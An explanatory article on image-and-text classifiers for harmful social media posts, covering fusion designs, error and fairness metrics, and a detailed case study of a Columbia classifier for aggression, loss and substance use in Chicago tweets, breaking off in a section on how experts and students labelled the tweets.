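# Image-and-text classifiers for harmful posts: accuracy, bias across communities, and the limits of automated moderation

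## How a classifier reads a post and how its errors are counted

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deleting them, hiding them behind a warning or showing them to fewer people. Software does much of this work on the large social platforms. Facebook and Instagram remove millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*.

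A classifier is a program that scores a post for a category, such as "threat" or "drug sales", and flags the post when the score passes a set value, the threshold. A multimodal classifier bases its score on both the image and the text. A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful post that it misses. In *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial services that read only text, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call an excess of false positives over-moderation and an excess of false negatives under-moderation. They argue that either does more damage when it falls systematically on particular social groups.

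### From upload to decision

An image and a caption that are each harmless alone can be threatening together. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a house at night, taken from across the street, with the caption "Sleep well, Dana". If Dana lives in that house and sees the post, the combination amounts to a threat. An image can also make a threatening caption harmless, as when "Tonight I destroy you" appears with a picture of a chessboard.

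A computer cannot compare a photograph with a sentence directly, so the classifier first turns both into numbers. An image encoder, a neural network trained on many pictures, converts the photograph into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. A text encoder does the same for the caption. Engineers train the encoders to produce similar embeddings for similar content. When the words are inside the picture, as in most memes, many systems run a text-recognition program first. The fusion step then combines image and text, and a final layer turns the combination into a score between 0 and 1. If the Dana post gets 0.72 for "threat", that can't be assumed to mean a 72% chance that the post is a threat until someone has checked the scores against real cases.

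Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. Suppose a platform automatically removes posts that score 0.95 or higher, sends those between 0.60 and 0.95 to a person, and leaves the rest alone. The Dana post would go to a person. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) reserved automatic removal for posts that were extremely likely to violate the rules. Meta ranks the posts that need human review by the severity of the possible harm, how fast people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break a rule, so a post that scores 0.72 and has nine views may wait a long time. The reviewers' decisions later serve as training data, so the next version of the classifier can reproduce their errors as well as their skill.

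Setting the thresholds means choosing which mistakes to accept. Meta gives the example of three nearly identical images: a piece of health misinformation, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a copy in which two changed words make the headline true. A system set too aggressively takes down the corrected version along with the original, while one set too loosely leaves the screenshot up.

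Large platforms also have too much content to run their best model on all of it. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step system at TikTok. A lightweight filter compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and drops 97.5% of the traffic, and a large model then scores the rest. This takes 1.5% of the computing needed to run the large model on every video. However, the large model never sees violations that the filter drops, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Such a filter would probably drop a harmful post with a picture of an ordinary house front, because the picture would resemble nothing in the bank.

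### Three ways of combining picture and words

The oldest design starts with an image model and a text model that engineers have trained separately. The Chicago classifier for aggression, loss and substance use is of this type. In late fusion, each model produces its own score, and a simple rule such as an average combines the scores. In early fusion, a single classifier receives both the image features and the text features. According to *MARMOT* (2021), a framework for classifying images and text together, the main advantage of late fusion is that it can handle posts that lack either an image or text. However, separate models cannot learn patterns that depend on both the image and the text.

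Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, state that limit exactly. A model is additive if its score is a sum of one part that depends only on the text and another that depends only on the image:

score(text, image) = f(text) + g(image)

Under such a model, replacing "New windows at last" with "Sleep well, Dana" raises the score by the same amount whether the picture shows a dark house or a teddy bear. The model can still catch the Dana post, but only by giving night-time houses and bedtime wishes high scores in general, so it will also flag many innocent posts that contain one of them and something else slightly suspicious. Early fusion alone does not remove the problem. A linear classifier on joined features multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, so it is additive too. Hessel and Lee built an artificial task whose answer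 depended on multiplying numbers that stood in for image and text features. A linear model got 52.8% of the answers right, compared with 50% for guessing and 99% for a small neural network.

A model that can represent such interactions may make little use of them. Hessel and Lee tested this by running a trained model on every pairing of text and image in a test set. They used the averages to compute the closest additive model, then compared its accuracy with the original's. On a visual question-answering test designed to require both text and image, removing the interactions cut accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. On seven tasks with ordinary image-and-text data, mostly from social media, accuracy often hardly fell. Good results on everyday posts are therefore weak evidence that a classifier would classify the Dana post correctly.

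A later design trains the two encoders together. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible matches between an image and a text, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity between the embeddings of the real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. Batches of 32,768 pairs force the encoders to learn a great deal about which words go with which pictures. The trained encoders place a photograph of a dog close to the words "a photo of a dog" in a shared space. Moderation researchers usually leave the two encoders unchanged and train a small classifier on their output.

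CLIP is good at recognising what a picture shows, including things that no moderation team has labelled. But it was trained to match captions with images, not to judge whether the combination is menacing. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the embeddings in CLIP-based systems are not sensitive enough to the small differences that make one meme hateful and a nearly identical one harmless. CLIP's original text encoder also accepts at most 76 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

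How well the classifier works then depends heavily on the fusion step. Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *GatedCLIP*, averaged CLIP's image and text embeddings, put a linear layer on top and did no better than guessing at telling hateful memes from harmless ones. One might expect this from Hessel and Lee's argument, since an average followed by a linear layer is additive and the memes came from a benchmark built to defeat additive models. Guo and colleagues then added trainable layers and a "gate", a number computed for each meme that sets how much weight the image gets relative to the text. Results improved but stayed well below those of stronger systems. Other researchers multiply image features by text features so that the classifier receives the interactions directly, an approach that *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025) traces to a system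 called Hate-CLIPper.

The newest design uses a vision-language model (VLM), a large model that takes images and text together and answers in words. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model converts the image into the same kind of tokens it uses for words and processes the whole sequence at once, so information passes between picture and caption at every layer. An operator can paste in the platform's rule on threats and ask whether the post breaks it. Wang and colleagues get a score that can be compared with a threshold by restricting the answer to "yes" or "no" and using the model's probability of "yes" relative to "no".

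Written rules are practical because a platform can change them overnight without retraining the model. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several VLMs the rules of the social network Bluesky in different amounts, from 242 words of label definitions to about 3,000 words that included the principles and detailed exceptions. The models were too strict when given only the short definitions. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and brought them closer to human judgement. When the researchers replaced the rules with earlier moderation decisions, the best model did about as well, but at nearly three times the cost.

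In the same study, models built for safety filtering did worse than general ones. Llama Guard, trained on a fixed list of harms, did worse than the general model it derives from, even when given Bluesky's rules. Shieldstral, which is meant to accept any policy, flagged 34% of a random sample of posts, of which people judged 2.7% harmful. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which describes another compact model of this kind, reports better results on its own tests.

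A VLM may detect the menace in the caption "Sleep well, Dana" under a picture of a dark house, but it cannot tell whether the person posting is Dana's stalker or her husband on a night shift, because neither the picture nor the caption contains that information. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models single posts without the surrounding conversation, which they name as a limitation. A good moderator would recognise when the evidence is insufficient, but VLMs are poor at this. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on 2,166 image-text cases built around the published rules of large platforms. One task was to say whether a case contained enough evidence for a decision or whether the outcome depended on missing information, such as a medical or educational purpose. The best model scored 64.5 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure defined below, on which coin-flipping would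 score about 50 at most.

In 2026, platforms mix these designs. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. A VLM writes a description of each video, guided by the company's rules. A fusion network combines the description with the title, on-screen text and other signals, and applies a separate threshold for each policy. Videos above a threshold go to a smaller VLM, fine-tuned on a million labelled examples, which labels each one "approve" or "violation" and names the rule. To catch violations the others missed, another model retrieves the three most similar past violations before classifying a video. The system replaced more than 1,000 single-policy models. In the company's simulations, the share of views going to missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146%.

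Bluesky uses an outside company's automated labels for sexual content, gore and self-harm, but people still assign its labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. A person would therefore have to catch the Dana post there. Meta announced a gradual move to more advanced systems in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) put AI's share of the company's content review at half by June. Researchers studying memes still often use CLIP with a small classifier on top.

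### Counting the errors

Every common measure of these classifiers starts from a table of counts. For example, a set of 10,000 posts might include 200 harmful ones, and a classifier might flag 175 posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Harmless | 35 | 9,765 | 9,800 |
| Total | 175 | 9,825 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all posts that are harmful, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 140 of 175, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here 35 of 9,800, or about 0.36%. The same 35 mistakes affect both precision and the false positive rate, but precision gives the chance that the platform was right to remove a post, while the false positive rate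 gives the chance that a harmless post will be flagged.

Accuracy is nearly useless here because a program that never flagged anything would be right on 98% of posts, almost as many as the classifier's 99%. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the classifier in the table, F1 is 0.75 on the harmful class and 0.995 on the harmless class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.87, so the small class counts as much as the large one. The program that flags nothing has a macro-F1 of 0.49.

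All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. To judge the scores themselves, researchers use measures that cover all thresholds. Suppose five posts, sorted from the highest score to the lowest, are harmful, harmless, harmless, harmful and harmless. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmful post scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each harmful post in the list. Here precision is 1 out of 1 at the first post and 2 out of 4 at the fourth, so average precision is 0.75. When there are several categories, such as threats, drugs and hate, the mean of their average precisions is called mAP.

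AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful posts are, but average precision does. If each harmless post in the list were replaced by ten, AUROC would still be 0.67, but average precision would drop to 0.55, because twenty harmless posts would now rank above the second harmful one. Harmful posts are rare on real platforms, so a classifier with a respectable AUROC can still fill a review queue with false alarms. In Wang and colleagues' TikTok tests, the older classifier had an AUROC of 0.65 but an area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, of only 0.31. A VLM without special training did slightly worse on both measures, but after fine-tuning on moderation decisions it reached 0.88 and 0.69.

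Majumdar and colleagues provide rare figures for ordinary traffic, based on 1,000 random Bluesky posts with images, 2.7% of which they judged harmful. Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless posts in the sample (precision 1.00) but found only 12% of the harmful ones. The best VLM, Gemini 3.5, found 67% with a precision of 0.55, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. Which system is better depends on what a flag triggers, since a precision of 0.55 would be alarming for automatic deletion but is quite serviceable for a queue that people check. The sample contained fewer than thirty harmful posts, though, so each one changes recall by about four percentage points.

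### Equal precision, unequal false positive rates

The counts in the table depend on one another, and the link between them matters a great deal for fairness. Call the number of posts N and the prevalence p. Then:

- There are p × N harmful posts, and the classifier correctly flags recall × p × N of them.
- For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. At a precision of 0.8 that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
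- The number of wrong flags is therefore recall × p × N × (1 − precision) / precision.
- There are (1 − p) × N harmless posts. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate (FPR), and N cancels out.

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) applied this equation to a dispute about software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The software's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, meaning that its precision was equal. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, and with prevalences that far apart, the two groups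 cannot have equal precision and also match on both error rates.

The same holds for posts. Suppose a classifier has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.7 for two groups of users, and 2% of posts are harmful in one group and 8% in the other. At 2% prevalence, the false positive rate is 0.0204 × 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.36%, as in the table. At 8%, it is 0.0870 × 0.25 × 0.7, or about 1.5%. A harmless post from the group with 8% prevalence is therefore more than four times as likely to be flagged, although a report on only precision and recall would show no difference between the groups.

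A platform could lower the higher false positive rate to 0.36%, but only by giving up equal recall or equal precision. If it kept precision at 80% for the group with 8% prevalence, recall would have to fall from 70% to about 16%, and most threats within that group, many of them presumably aimed at its own members, would stay up. Keeping recall at 70% would instead require a precision of about 94% for that group. A better classifier would reduce these errors, but no choice of threshold could make precision, recall and the false positive rate all equal across groups with different prevalence.

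*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for the scores themselves. The first of its three conditions is that scores match the actual rate of harm in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the posts with a score of 0.7 are harmful. The second is that harmless posts get the same average score in every group, and the third is that harmful posts do too. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal across the groups. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so a team of human moderators faces the same conflict.

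None of this justifies a gap in false positive rates. The equation shows that a difference in prevalence is enough to produce one. A classifier that misreads a group's slang will also produce one, usually with lower precision for that group. AUROC may not reveal the problem. In a pretrial example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), AUROC was almost the same for black and white defendants (0.76 and 0.75), but the false positive rates were far apart.

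The same work warns against using a group's false positive rate to measure its welfare, because the rate also depends on how many easy cases the group posts. Suppose users in the group with 8% prevalence post another 9,200 holiday photos that no classifier would flag. The group's false positive rate halves, to about 0.76%, but the same number of harmless posts come down. An audit therefore needs the counts as well as the rates.

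### Who decides which posts are harmful

Measuring prevalence, precision and recall requires knowing which posts are harmful. In practice, these measures depend on labels from annotators, people who classify posts to train or test a classifier, and those labels can be wrong. Chouldechova raises the same worry about the court data, which record who was caught reoffending rather than who reoffended. If the police catch reoffenders from one group more often, the recorded prevalence is wrong, and so is any verdict on fairness based on it.

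A post's label can depend on the definition used and on who applies it. Herrmann and colleagues had 2,030 memes from an existing collection labelled again under new definitions. Originally, 35% were labelled hateful. Under the new definitions, 37% were labelled intolerant, meaning that they attacked groups or pluralism, and 44% were labelled uncivil in tone. Agreement between annotators was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two experts reached about 0.78 with each other but only about 0.4 with a trained non-expert.

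The spread is wider still for Bluesky, where the platform's own system had labelled 0.6% of the random posts and Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% harmful. The researchers labelled the posts themselves, without professional moderators, and agreed well overall (a kappa of 0.81). But in hard cases, where one VLM called a post rude and another called it safe, two of the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

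Such disagreements can greatly change the result of an audit. In the earlier example of the group with 8% prevalence, 800 of 10,000 posts were labeled harmful, and the classifier flagged 560 of them along with 140 posts labeled harmless. Suppose that outsiders supplied those labels, and that domain experts, here annotators from the community itself, would call only 200 of the 800 posts harmful. If the classifier flagged 70% of these 200, as it did of the 800, then 140 of its 700 flags are correct. By the experts' labels, precision is 20% and the false positive rate is 5.7% (560 of 9,800), compared with 80% and 1.5% by the outsiders' labels.

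## The Chicago classifier for aggression, loss and substance use

Outreach workers in Chicago try to calm disputes before anyone shoots, partly by reading social media for taunts, threats and grief. In 2016 gun homicides in the city rose by 58%, and there were far too many posts to read by hand. Some of the workers asked researchers at Columbia University for software that would pick out the tweets they most needed to see. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting classifier, which is designed to detect aggression, loss and substance use in tweets with images. It wasn't built for moderation, since some of the tweets it is meant to find, such as those mourning a friend, break no platform's rules. But it could also be used to rank posts for deletion, and the published results are detailed enough to work out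 what would happen.

### Two earlier classifiers that read only text

The work began with the Twitter account of Gakirah Barnes, a Chicago gang member who died in a shooting in April 2014, aged 17. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) describes how two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence explained about 800 tweets by Barnes and the people she talked to. Social workers then turned the explanations into labels. Aggressive tweets often followed tweets about a death, so the researchers wanted to detect grief as well as threats.

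In the same year, Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a first classifier on these tweets in *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth*. A standard program for labelling parts of speech, trained on news reports, got only 35% of the words right. Slang dictionaries were often wrong too. In these tweets, for example, "smoke" can mean "kill". The classifier used support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary that best separates two classes of examples. One SVM picked out tweets that expressed either aggression or loss, and another told the two apart. On 102 test tweets, the system found 92% of the aggressive ones with a precision of 47%, meaning that 47% of the tweets it labelled aggressive were aggressive. Blevins and colleagues accepted the low precision because outreach workers would read the flagged tweets and decide whether to step in.

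*Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) used 4,936 labelled tweets, of which only 329 were aggressive. When the team retrained the older design on this larger and more realistic set, its F1 for aggression was just 0.34. Their own neural network, which also used the poster's recent tweets and past exchanges with the people the tweet mentioned, reached 0.42. One tweet seemed to be about getting high, but it was an insult, because the name in it belonged to a dead member of a rival gang. The network classified it correctly only with the added context.

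Much of the improvement came from word embeddings that Chang and colleagues trained on about a million tweets from the same social network. With these embeddings and no context, F1 for aggression was 0.38. F1 was 0.27 with embeddings trained on 1.1 million tweets in African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. That was slightly worse than with random starting values. A model tuned to AAE in general would therefore not have been a good model for these young people.

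### How the classifier works

Blandfort and colleagues started from Barnes's account and the 14 people she communicated with most, then followed connections outward to find 200 users in Chicago neighbourhoods with high rates of violence. All of them had suggested on Twitter that they had a tie to a gang or crew. In February 2017 the researchers downloaded these users' tweets and dropped retweets, quote tweets and tweets without an image. They kept at most 20 tweets per user so that the busiest accounts would not dominate, which left 1,851 tweets by 173 users.

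The three categories are broad:

- Aggression covers insults, threats, mentions of physical violence and plans for retaliation.
- Loss covers grief, trauma, sadness, and the death or imprisonment of a friend or loved one.
- Substance use covers any mention or picture of a drug, but not alcohol or cigarettes.

A tweet can belong to several categories or to none, so each category has its own yes-or-no classifier. Two social work students and two domain experts labelled every tweet, and another annotator settled disagreements between the students.

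The team also chose nine things to look for in the pictures: handguns, long guns, joints, marijuana, lean (a codeine drink), money, tattoos, hand gestures and people. Each had to be useful for violence prevention, visible enough for software to detect, and common enough to yield examples. The computer scientists were puzzled by photographs of people holding handguns by an extended ammunition clip, until their colleagues explained that the clip is a status symbol and that holding the gun this way shows it off.

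The classifier uses the words and word pairs in each tweet's text, their parts of speech, and scores from a dictionary that rates words for qualities such as pleasantness. Two small neural networks, one processing words and the other characters, each add 100 numbers to the description of the text. For the image, a network called Inception-v3, trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, summarises the whole picture. An object detector called Faster R-CNN draws boxes around handguns, joints and the other concepts, and the classifier counts them.

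In the early-fusion version, all these features go into one SVM per category. In the late-fusion version, each type of feature has its own SVM, and a final SVM combines their probabilities, which is more flexible than averaging them. The researchers preferred SVMs to a larger neural network because SVMs can learn from small datasets. An SVM with a curved boundary, the type they used for most features, can in principle represent cases where a caption changes the meaning of a picture, but it probably learned few of them from roughly 1,500 tweets.

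Blandfort and colleagues tested the system by splitting the tweets into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until every part had served as the test set. They put all of a user's tweets in the same part so that the classifier could not score well by recognising that person's living room or favourite phrase. Chang and colleagues shuffled individual tweets instead, so the same person could appear in both training and test data, which may have inflated their results somewhat.

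### What the pictures added

The scores below are average precision, with mAP in the last column.

| Input | Aggression | Loss | Substance use | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Text only, early fusion | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Text only, late fusion | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Images only, early fusion | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Images only, late fusion | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
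| Text and images, early fusion | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Text and images, late fusion | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Combining images and text raised mAP from 0.51 to 0.60, a relative gain of 18%, but the scores for individual categories show no sign that it helped much with any of them. On aggression, images alone scored 0.55 and the combined system 0.53. On substance use, images alone scored 0.51 and the combined system at best 0.48. On loss, adding images to text raised the score from 0.81 to 0.82. Differences this small, from five test runs on a small dataset, may well be noise.

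Fusion raises the mean because the text classifier does badly on aggression and substance use, and the image classifier does badly on loss. Using the image classifier for the first two categories and the text classifier for loss would give a mean of (0.55 + 0.81 + 0.51) / 3, or 0.62, slightly more than either fused system. This comparison slightly favors the single classifiers, because the better one for each category is chosen after seeing the results. Fusion was still more convenient here, because one design did reasonably well on all three categories without anyone having to know beforehand whether text or images mattered more.

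The words with the most weight for loss were "free", "miss", "bro", "love" and "you", which may help explain why loss is so easy to detect from text. "Free" often appears in wishes for a friend's release from prison. For substance use, the words included "smoke", "cup" and "purple", which name things that can also appear in photos. The strongest signs of aggression in the text were two emojis, a middle finger and a syringe, followed by "opps" (rivals), "pipe" and "2017". "2017" has no obvious link to aggression and might not have made the list with a larger dataset.

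### One vote makes a tweet positive

Blandfort and colleagues counted a tweet as aggressive if at least one annotator had marked it as aggressive. Under that rule, 457 of the 1,851 tweets were aggressive, compared with 185 under a majority vote. The choice of rule made less difference for loss (397 versus 308) and substance use (365 versus 268), because annotators agreed on those more often.

The rule makes sense for a filter that serves social workers, because a missed tweet might precede a shooting, and reading a needlessly flagged one takes about a minute. The annotator in the minority may also be the only one who recognised a face or a street corner. The researchers argued that any reading of such tweets depends partly on the reader, so even a majority vote could lose important ones.

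The same rule would be indefensible for automatic removal. Of the 457 "aggressive" tweets, 272 had no majority behind the label, yet a system that deleted all 457 would score perfectly on this test. The fused classifier's precision on aggression, 0.48 with early fusion, counts these contested tweets as correct flags. If the classifier flagged contested tweets as readily as clear ones, only about 19% of the tweets it flagged would be ones that a majority called aggressive. The real figure is probably higher, because clear cases tend to be easier to detect.

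### What would happen on ordinary traffic

About 25% of the tweets in the dataset were aggressive under the one-vote rule. With early fusion, the classifier had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.51. Those three numbers are enough to calculate the false positive rate with the formula given earlier:

FPR = (0.25 / 0.75) × (0.52 / 0.48) × 0.51 ≈ 0.18

The classifier flagged about 18% of the tweets that no annotator considered aggressive. Nearly half of its flags were still correct because the sample contained so many aggressive tweets.

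Suppose a platform ran the classifier on 10,000 tweets, of which 100 (1%) were aggressive. It would catch 51 of those, but it would also flag about 1,820 of the other 9,900. Precision would fall to about 3% (51 of roughly 1,870) only because aggressive tweets are rarer in this example. In Chang and colleagues' sample, which came from the same community, 6.7% of tweets were aggressive, and the same error rates would give a precision of about 17%.

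The calculation assumes that the false positive rate stays at 18%, and it might not. Harmless tweets by people with gang ties, full of slang and hand signs, are harder to classify than holiday photographs. Results from Majumdar and colleagues show how much such difficulty can raise the rate. They tested their models on random Bluesky posts and on 1,000 posts chosen for their similarity to posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and judged 34.6% of the chosen posts harmful. On the chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.87, which imply a false positive rate of about 11.5%. On the random posts, the implied rate was 1.5%, although precision was only 0.55.

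If the Chicago classifier's false positive rate fell as steeply on ordinary traffic, and its recall held up, about one flag in six would be correct at 1% prevalence. That is much better than 3%, but still far too low for automatic deletion. The false positive rate could also rise, because the classifier relies heavily on guns to detect aggression, and ordinary traffic contains hunters, gamers and film stills, all absent from its training data.

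### From Tumblr to Twitter

To find out how much a perfect object detector would help, Blandfort and colleagues replaced the detector's output with boxes that people had drawn by hand. A classifier using only these boxes reached an average precision of 0.72 on substance use, higher than any system in the table above. With the detector's own boxes, it reached 0.33. On aggression, the scores were 0.54 with the hand-drawn boxes and 0.41 with the detector's. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the hand-drawn boxes. The aggression score fell by 0.15 without handguns and by 0.09 without hand gestures. The substance use score fell by 0.28 without joints.

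The software failed mostly at detecting the objects. Because some of them were rare in the tweets, the team had added images from Tumblr, a blogging site, which they found by keyword. They trained the detector on both sources together and tested it on each separately.

| Concept | Examples, Twitter | Examples, Tumblr | Average precision, Twitter | Average precision, Tumblr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
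| Person | 1,368 | 74 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Hand gesture | 572 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Tattoo | 227 | 33 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Joint | 185 | 113 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Handgun | 164 | 41 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Money | 107 | 138 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Marijuana | 56 | 154 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Lean | 43 | 116 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Long gun | 15 | 105 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Mean (mAP) | | | 0.29 | 0.81 |

The detector's mAP was 0.54 on the Tumblr and Twitter images combined, but this figure represents neither source well, because the detector did worse on the Twitter images. A keyword search for guns on Tumblr tends to return pictures with the weapon large and in the middle, while in the tweets the gun is usually one detail in a picture of something else. A shortage of Twitter examples cannot fully explain the gap, because the detector had four times as many handguns from Twitter as from Tumblr and still did far worse on the Twitter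 ones. A few of the figures come from very small samples, such as the one for hand gestures on Tumblr, which is based on only two examples, but the gap appears for every concept.

The tweet classifier performed better when it used all boxes with a detector confidence of at least 0.1 than when it used only those of at least 0.5. The researchers suspected that it had learned to use the detector's false positives. If so, some of its performance depended on errors that might not recur in other people's photographs.

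### Newer models on guns, drugs and gestures

All of these scores are outdated by 2026 standards. An engineer starting now would probably replace the separate text and image networks with CLIP or a VLM. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.84 on safety benchmarks with images for the model that flagged a third of ordinary Bluesky posts. In that model's training data, the developers labeled an image-text pair unsafe if either part was unsafe alone. A model cannot learn from such pairs to catch the Dana post or to clear the one with the chessboard.

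Newer object detectors accept the name of an object as text and look for it without special training. *LLMDet* (2025) compared detectors of this type and reported an average precision of 0.72 to 0.73 on a collection of pistol images. The same detectors scored about 0.01 or less on plant diseases and Uno cards, so a good result for pistols does not guarantee one for a cup of lean.

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, tested several models on two sets of gun images. On a set of weapons, their own model got 99% right, GPT-4o 83%, Llama Guard 3 26%, and an older detector built only for weapons 74%. On a set of pictures of gunmen, their model got 73%, GPT-4o 72%, and the weapon detector 45%. Guns in people's hands may still be harder to recognise than guns on display, as they were in the Chicago tweets. These figures don't measure false alarms, because the sets must consist almost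 entirely of pictures that deserve a flag, given that models that cannot flag weapons scored exactly zero. Hang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion*, measured both misses and false alarms on 790 images of drugs, sex, violence and extremism. Their system, which marks the offending objects in a picture, found 86% of them with a precision of 78%.

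*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six VLMs could tell which of 500 social media videos featured drugs, alcohol or tobacco. Its authors work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, so the standard was what advertisers dislike rather than what platforms forbid. F1 ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.98 for professional reviewers. Adding pictures to the text and transcripts raised F1 by only one to four points, perhaps because people in videos tend to talk about what they are doing. Among the errors, two models flagged a video titled "grass dealer" that was about a lawn care company.

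These F1 scores look much higher than the Chicago results, but 48% of the videos were positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.99, which at that prevalence implies a false positive rate of about 19%, roughly the same as the Chicago classifier's on aggression. At 1% prevalence, its precision would be about 5%. GPT-4o had a lower false positive rate, about 5%. Both models are older than those Majumdar and colleagues tested, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

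Hand gestures may be the hardest part of the Chicago task for a general model. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) showed vision-language models photographs of 25 gestures and asked how offensive each would be in a given country. GPT-4o and two other models recognised 70% to 87% of the offensive cases but only 30% to 42% of the inoffensive ones. They recognised even fewer inoffensive cases when the researchers added a description of the scene. The test used widely documented gestures such as the thumbs-up and crossed fingers, so a sign that insults one particular Chicago gang would presumably be harder to classify.

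### Private tweets and a public method

Other researchers cannot simply test a newer model on the Chicago tweets, because Blandfort and colleagues refused to release them. The users were young people of colour from marginalised neighbourhoods, already exposed to surveillance and criminalisation by the police, and the researchers thought publication could harm them further. They decided to release only the numerical features, which are enough to train another SVM but cannot be used to test a VLM, which needs the picture and the caption. The group had become more cautious over time. Blevins and colleagues had put their labelled tweets online in 2016, and Chang and colleagues offered tweet identifiers to researchers who signed an agreement on their use.

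The team tried to get the users' consent, but nobody replied. They used public tweets, left out accounts that were private or became private during the study, and encrypted the data. They also reworded any tweets they showed in presentations so that a search would not lead to the author.

Blandfort and colleagues say that they built the tools to help social workers understand and prevent violence, not to improve surveillance systems. They contrast their work with the City of Chicago's attempt to predict who would be involved in a shooting, which critics had attacked for its secrecy and possible reliance on racially biased records. In related papers by members of the same group, however, Patton and colleagues intended to provide their tools to government as well as community organisations, and Chang and colleagues left violence prevention organisations to decide whether and when to involve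 the police. The researchers could withhold their data, but they published the method in full, so a police department with its own list of accounts could train a similar classifier without asking them.

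## Who labelled the Chicago tweets, and where they disagreed

Most of the labels behind the Chicago classifier came from two domain experts who knew the neighbourhoods and two social work students who did not. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) compared the four sets of labels and found that the experts had called far more tweets aggressive than the students had.

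### How the experts and the students worked

A violence prevention organisation in Chicago found the two experts, a man in his early twenties from the community and a woman in her late twenties who did outreach work for the organisation. Both are African American. The researchers showed them how to use the labelling software but gave them no definition of aggression, loss or substance use, because they wanted to learn from the experts what those words should cover. The experts usually finished labelling within 48 hours of receiving the tweets.

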